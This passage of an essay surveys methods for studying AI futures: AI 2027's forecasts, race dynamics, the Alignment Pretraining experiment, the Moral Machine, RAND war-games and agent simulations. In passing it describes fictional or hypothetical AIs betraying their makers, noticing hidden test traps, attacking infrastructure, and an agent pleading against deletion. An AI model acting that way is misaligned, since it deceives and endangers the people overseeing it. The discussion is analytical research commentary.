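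Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes *AI 2027* in two main ways. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to what happened in 2025 than the original's lead of three to nine months. It also changes what follows when OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, a discovery that leads to Agent-4's shutdown in the original's slowdown ending. Lifland was disappointed that so few alternatives of this quality appeared. When only one scenario is famous, readers easily take it for the central prediction, although *AI 2027*'s authors call it one of many possible futures and say they explored many other branches while writing.

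The title caused the most confusion. When Kokotajlo's team began writing, 2027 was his median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

Their defence is that 2027 was still the most likely single year, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the decades after that. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

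This is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, and the team did publish its medians. But the title was a poor way to inform the public. Lifland concedes that people focused on the year more than the team expected, and in November 2025 the project added a note to its website explaining the year.

The forecasts have kept changing. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, with a 20% chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for AI that fully automates coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the project was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a story's dates stay fixed, and most of its readers will never see the updates.

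### When a story changes what it describes

Unlike astronomers' searches for other civilisations, *AI 2027* could alter what it describes, because the people who might bring about its events can read it, and so, in a sense, can the AI systems it is about.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first. They trace the idea partly to Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 listed competition among the reasons to expect superhuman machines. He reasoned that people would do anything to build them first because there was so much to gain. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to join the race, and joining it makes the belief look better founded.

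A story can start this process by changing what one side expects of the other. For example, a country might plan to pause its AI programme as long as it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to pause too. It estimates the chance at 70%, so it is ready to pause. Then its officials read a gripping scenario in which the rival steals a model and keeps going, and their estimate drops to 50%. They decide to race, and the rival sees this and races too, which makes the scenario look accurate.

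Parts of *AI 2027* support such a reading. The characters repeatedly refuse to slow down because China is close behind, which is true in the story. But the race ends with the AIs betraying both the United States and China, so an official who believes the whole story has less reason to want to win. *AI 2027* presents neither ending as a recommendation. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen in support of a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the two countries, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

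Neither effect has been easy to measure. *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, makes the broader accusation that speculation about AI drives what the industry does. His paper is a polemic against the whole field of existential risk, and Fisher and Severini offer a historical argument, so neither isolates the effect of any one story. Testimony from someone who, like Szilard, read a particular story and acted differently because of it would be better evidence.

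The 65% is unlikely to be the result of a slowdown prompted by *AI 2027* itself, since the story had been out for only nine months of 2025 and nobody had agreed to slow down. In principle, though, a story can lower its own score by helping to prevent what it describes, as in Brin's self-preventing prophecies.

The effect on AI systems is easier to test, because researchers can train a model twice on different text. *AI 2027* describes how the effect might work. A language model first learns to predict text by many authors, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. In that role, it draws on what it has learned about how AI assistants behave. The AI Futures Project thinks this explains why science fiction clichés appear in real models' behaviour. Amodei worries that stories of rebellious machines could affect models in the same way.

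Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with a controlled experiment. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and varied how much the training text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

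This is much better evidence than a chatbot once sounding like a film villain, because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers chose how many synthetic documents to add, so the figures don't show how much one novel or website matters among all of a commercial model's training data. The researchers also varied discussion of AI in general, not just fiction, so a research paper on deceptive AI might have as much influence as *The Terminator*, or more.

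If the effect is large in commercial models, people who write about AI risk face an awkward choice, because a detailed account of how an AI might deceive its makers helps the people guarding against it but might also help the AI. Developers could leave such accounts out of the training text. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries something similar by removing mentions of the traps it uses to test its models, but the models guess that the traps exist anyway. *AI 2027* is fiction, so this isn't evidence that filtering would fail.

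## Science fiction science: experiments on simulated futures

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a general way of studying the future, in which behavioural scientists simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet and observe what people do with it. The method directly challenges the idea that only fiction can study the future, because it uses scenarios from science fiction in experiments.

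Experiments on simulated futures are meant to avoid a dilemma that David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still control it but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around the technology, making it hard to change. Companies that began selling genetically modified food in the 1990s, for example, didn't expect the public to object so strongly. A contributor to the blog Naked Capitalism, who worked next to a leading laboratory in the 1980s, recalls that the plant biologists there never considered that the public might object.

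### Turning a story into an experiment

The researchers choose a technology that seems likely to arrive, build a simulation of it and recruit present-day people to use it. They randomly assign participants to different versions, then measure what each group thinks and does. In the Nautilus article *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon explain how they would apply this method to Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects". Its characters spend years raising intelligent digital pets called digients. When the company behind the pets goes bankrupt, the owners must either let the pets disappear or pay a large sum to move them to another platform.

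In the proposed experiment, a participant spends an hour teaching words and puzzles to an AI agent that learns her name and remembers her jokes. The researchers then tell her that she has earned a $20 bonus and that they are about to delete the agent. She can let them delete the agent, give up half the bonus to save it, or make another $5 by selling it to a company whose plans are vague.

The researchers would then vary the details. The agent might say nothing in one version and say that it is afraid of deletion in another. Suppose 200 people see each version, and 80 (40%) save the silent agent while 130 (65%) save the one that says it is afraid. Since participants were assigned to versions at random, the agent's plea probably caused the difference.

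Chiang decided what every owner in his story would do, whereas the experimenters would let participants decide for themselves, as the researchers in the shutdown experiment let Claude decide.

The method tests how people respond to a machine whose behaviour the researchers choose. In an experiment with a robot boss, the robot blinked and moved its neck by itself, but experimenters watching through cameras controlled its decisions. Many participants really did obey it, even when its instructions made them uncomfortable. In the digient experiment, too, the researchers would decide how the machine behaves. This is a serious limitation for the study of AI risk, where the machine's behaviour is often the main thing we don't know.

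### Why the results might not hold

Ordinary laboratory findings tend to become less accurate as society changes, but science fiction scientists hope theirs will become accurate once the technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues name three things that could prevent this.

Participants may not behave as future users will. People are poor at predicting their own feelings, even in situations they know well. The technology may also turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction. Society may change too, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

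The remedy for the first problem is realism. Researchers can describe a technology in words, add pictures, put participants in virtual reality, or stage a physical encounter like the one with the robot boss. The most immersive simulations include the habitats in the Utah desert where volunteers live as if they were on Mars. Realism matters because participants fill in whatever a description leaves out, some of them from science fiction. Someone asked a vague question about military robots may answer from memories of *The Terminator*. But a very detailed simulation contains more of the experimenters' own vision of the future, and participants may respond to what they think the experimenters expect.

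Realism doesn't help if researchers simulate the wrong technology or the wrong society. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a technology that already has at least a small-scale prototype, would have effects quickly, and wouldn't change everything at once. Their example of what to avoid is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which free supersonic flying cars lead to the collapse of nation states. Nobody is close to building such cars, a state takes years to collapse, and participants could hardly imagine living in the society that followed.

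They therefore think researchers should study AI in narrow applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, because it is hard to design experiments around the most ambitious scenarios, which are the ones that make people turn to fiction.

### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon were among the researchers.

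Each visitor saw 13 accidents, each with two possible outcomes in which the car killed different groups of up to five characters. One accident was random, and the other 12 covered six comparisons twice each: male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, human or pet, and more or fewer lives. The website also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. By varying all nine factors at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered when it competed with the others.

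They measured the strength of a preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If the car must spare one group or the other, the two probabilities add to 1, so they are about 0.745 and 0.255, which means people saved the young about three times out of four. The other strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives.

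Countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern group that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern group of mostly Latin American countries. The visitors chose to take part, so they didn't represent their countries exactly. The scenarios also left out all uncertainty, but a real car couldn't determine for sure who was in the road or who would die.

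In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suggested that the website had produced some of these preferences by offering only two choices. They asked British and American participants general questions, such as whether cars should save men or women. When people had to choose, 87.7% chose women, but when another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Most people also chose equal treatment when asked about age.

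In their answer, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. Bigman and Gray had tried another wording that did mention killing, and on half the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. The Moral Machine had also let people state their preferences directly, by moving a slider that they could leave in the middle. On gender and fitness, the most common answer among 585,531 users was to treat people equally. On age, most still leaned towards saving the young. (Each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier decisions, which may have influenced where they left it.)

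So the two sides largely agree about gender, where the original preference was weak, and disagree about age. Awad and colleagues allow that people may not yet have settled preferences on such matters, which is the first of the three threats to validity. The dispute also shows that experimenters can strongly influence the result through the options they offer participants. A novelist can influence readers in the same way by giving a character only two ways out.

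People's answers can also depend on who is asking and why. In earlier studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. A questionnaire limited to ethics would not have revealed this difference.

Other critics object to the use of such results. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that using these dilemmas to validate a car's decision-making misunderstands what philosophical dilemmas are for. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, notes that some of the public's answers are unethical, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. Both objections are fair as warnings to programmers. They matter less if the aim is to learn how the public will react, but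 the Moral Machine hasn't clearly achieved that either. Rahwan and colleagues credit it with informing public debate and policy, but that use doesn't show that the results predicted anything.

Researchers can also pose the dilemmas to AI models, as *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) did with ChatGPT and other models. This removes the human actor behind the robot, but it only measures the answers of models that already exist. Researchers cannot test a superintelligence today, or ask people who will be born in 2150 how they feel about living with one.

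### Four other methods

Several other methods of studying the future of AI combine observation and assumption in different ways. The table also includes a novel for comparison.

| Method | What researchers observe | What they assume | How far ahead it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction science | Choices of present-day people | The technology and its setting | Usually a few years |
| Role-playing exercise | Decisions and arguments of players | The crisis and the rules | Months to decades |
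| Simulation with AI agents | Behaviour of current models | The simulated world, and that later models will be similar | No definite date |
| Historical analogy | Past events | That AI resembles the past case | As far as the resemblance holds |
| Formal economic model | Often nothing new | Who the actors are and what they want | Any distance |
| Novel | Nothing | The premise and all that follows | Any distance |

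*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes role-playing exercises in which RAND asked four groups to act as the American president's national security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents that have spread around the world and that no one controls.

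The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but needed China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Every group also doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. These are useful findings about the problems a government would face, and 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, who should be familiar with such problems. But the players didn't discover that AI agents would attack, because RAND had written that into the scenario. Girven counts 52 runs of nine such scenarios in about a year. More runs will teach RAND more about how officials react to a rogue AI, but not about how likely one is.

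Some exercises leave more to the players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Players regularly stole one another's models, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in private. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

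The 43 games are not independent evidence about the future, because they shared a broadly similar design and the evidence from them is mainly the recollections of three people who helped create the game. The three admit that their mostly Western players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, and that a confident performance may still be inaccurate. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to shake players' assumptions, and the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality.

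**Simulations with AI agents.** A simulation can replace the human players with language models. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, describes one based on the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would live in fear of one another until they agreed to obey a ruler. The agents start selfish and ungoverned in a world of limited resources. They then make agreements, give an authority the power to enforce them, and become stable and prosperous.

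The researchers didn't script that ending, but Hobbes described it, and the language models' training data presumably includes a good deal about him. It is therefore hard to tell whether the agents worked out a solution to their problem or reproduced his. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online technology forum, sets a suitable standard by requiring a simulation to reproduce the right overall patterns for the right reasons. Agents can also take on the beliefs and biases of the human groups in their training data, so a familiar result may only reflect that data.

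People can behave alike without following a social norm, as when they all open umbrellas because it has started to rain. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for treating agents' convergence on the same behaviour as a norm without measuring what the agents expected of one another.

These doubts matter most when the agents stand in for people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes studying groups of agents for their own sake, in which case researchers observe their subject directly. This is the only method in the table that regularly shows what AI systems do without a script. For example, groups of agents develop shared conventions without central direction, and according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), these conventions can later be overturned once enough agents depart from them. The weakness is that future models may behave quite differently.

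Players of Intelligence Rising often refused to believe that one company could become rich enough to take control of the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues remind them of the East India Company, which became a dominant power in the 1700s. This example shows that a company can rule, but not that an AI company is likely to. Many companies have become rich without governing anybody, and an analyst can usually find a historical precedent to support either alarm or reassurance.

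The most common comparison is with nuclear weapons. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. The differences between the two technologies can be the most useful part of such comparisons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the theft of an advanced AI to Nazi Germany capturing the American bomb laboratories in 1944. No German army could have reached Los Alamos, but thieves can copy a model over a network. A government that used the Manhattan Project to estimate how long a lead in AI would last might therefore be badly wrong.

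**Formal economic models.** RAND has also applied game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to the race for AGI. In an invented example, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, each gets 60 points, and if both race, each gets 30. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each country does better by racing, whether the other pauses (80 instead of 60) or races (30 instead of 20), so both race and get 30, although both would have gotten 60 by pausing.

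Now suppose that an AI built in a hurry is more dangerous, so that racing alone is worth only 50. If p is the probability that the other country pauses, then

value of pausing = 60p + 20(1 − p)

value of racing = 50p + 30(1 − p).

Pausing is now better whenever p is above 0.5. The countries need to trust each other a little more, but they no longer need to change what they want. Changing one number that nobody has measured therefore leads to very different advice.

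Readers can't tell from the model which number is right, but they can see exactly where the disagreement lies. A novel about the same race would contain similar assumptions, but readers would have to rewrite the book to see how changing one affected the ending.

### Whether these methods need fiction

All of these methods need somebody to imagine a scenario first. The digient experiment comes directly from Chiang, and Rahwan and colleagues link research on how robots should weigh their own interests to Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. They see writers as supplying scenarios for scientists to test. Novelists can also help researchers work out which questions to ask. The contributor to Naked Capitalism thinks the biggest problem with Rahwan and colleagues' method is that researchers generally don't know this beforehand.

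RAND's exercise relies on fiction even more directly, because it couldn't begin without the 26 deaths in Los Angeles that RAND invented. A formal model doesn't require an invented scene, although Naudé took the premise of his game about alien civilisations from a novel.

But researchers can find scenarios without reading novels. The Moral Machine grew out of a philosophical puzzle about runaway trolleys and a debate among ethicists and transport experts. RAND chose its crisis because people already discussed AI cyberattacks and loss of control as threats to national security. Rahwan and colleagues also recommend backcasting, in which analysts choose a desirable future and work out what would have to happen to reach it. Stories can also suggest poor questions. In one early survey on nanotechnology, respondents chose which risk was most important to avoid, and the options included the uncontrolled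 spread of tiny self-replicating robots, which was a much more common subject in novels than in laboratory research.

*A Disneyland Without Children* shows how a story might raise questions for researchers to test. Its plot depends on shareholders not selling in time, so experimenters could give participants shares in a simulated company that replaces its managers with AI, pay them rising dividends, and see when they sell. The plot also depends on AI companies surviving by trading with one another, so researchers could let AI agents trade without human customers and see whether money keeps circulating. An economist could calculate how much farmland people could afford with 2% of the world's wealth. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* could have come up with much the same questions. Any of the three results could count against the story, but even if all of them supported it, they wouldn't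 show whether the planet would end up empty.
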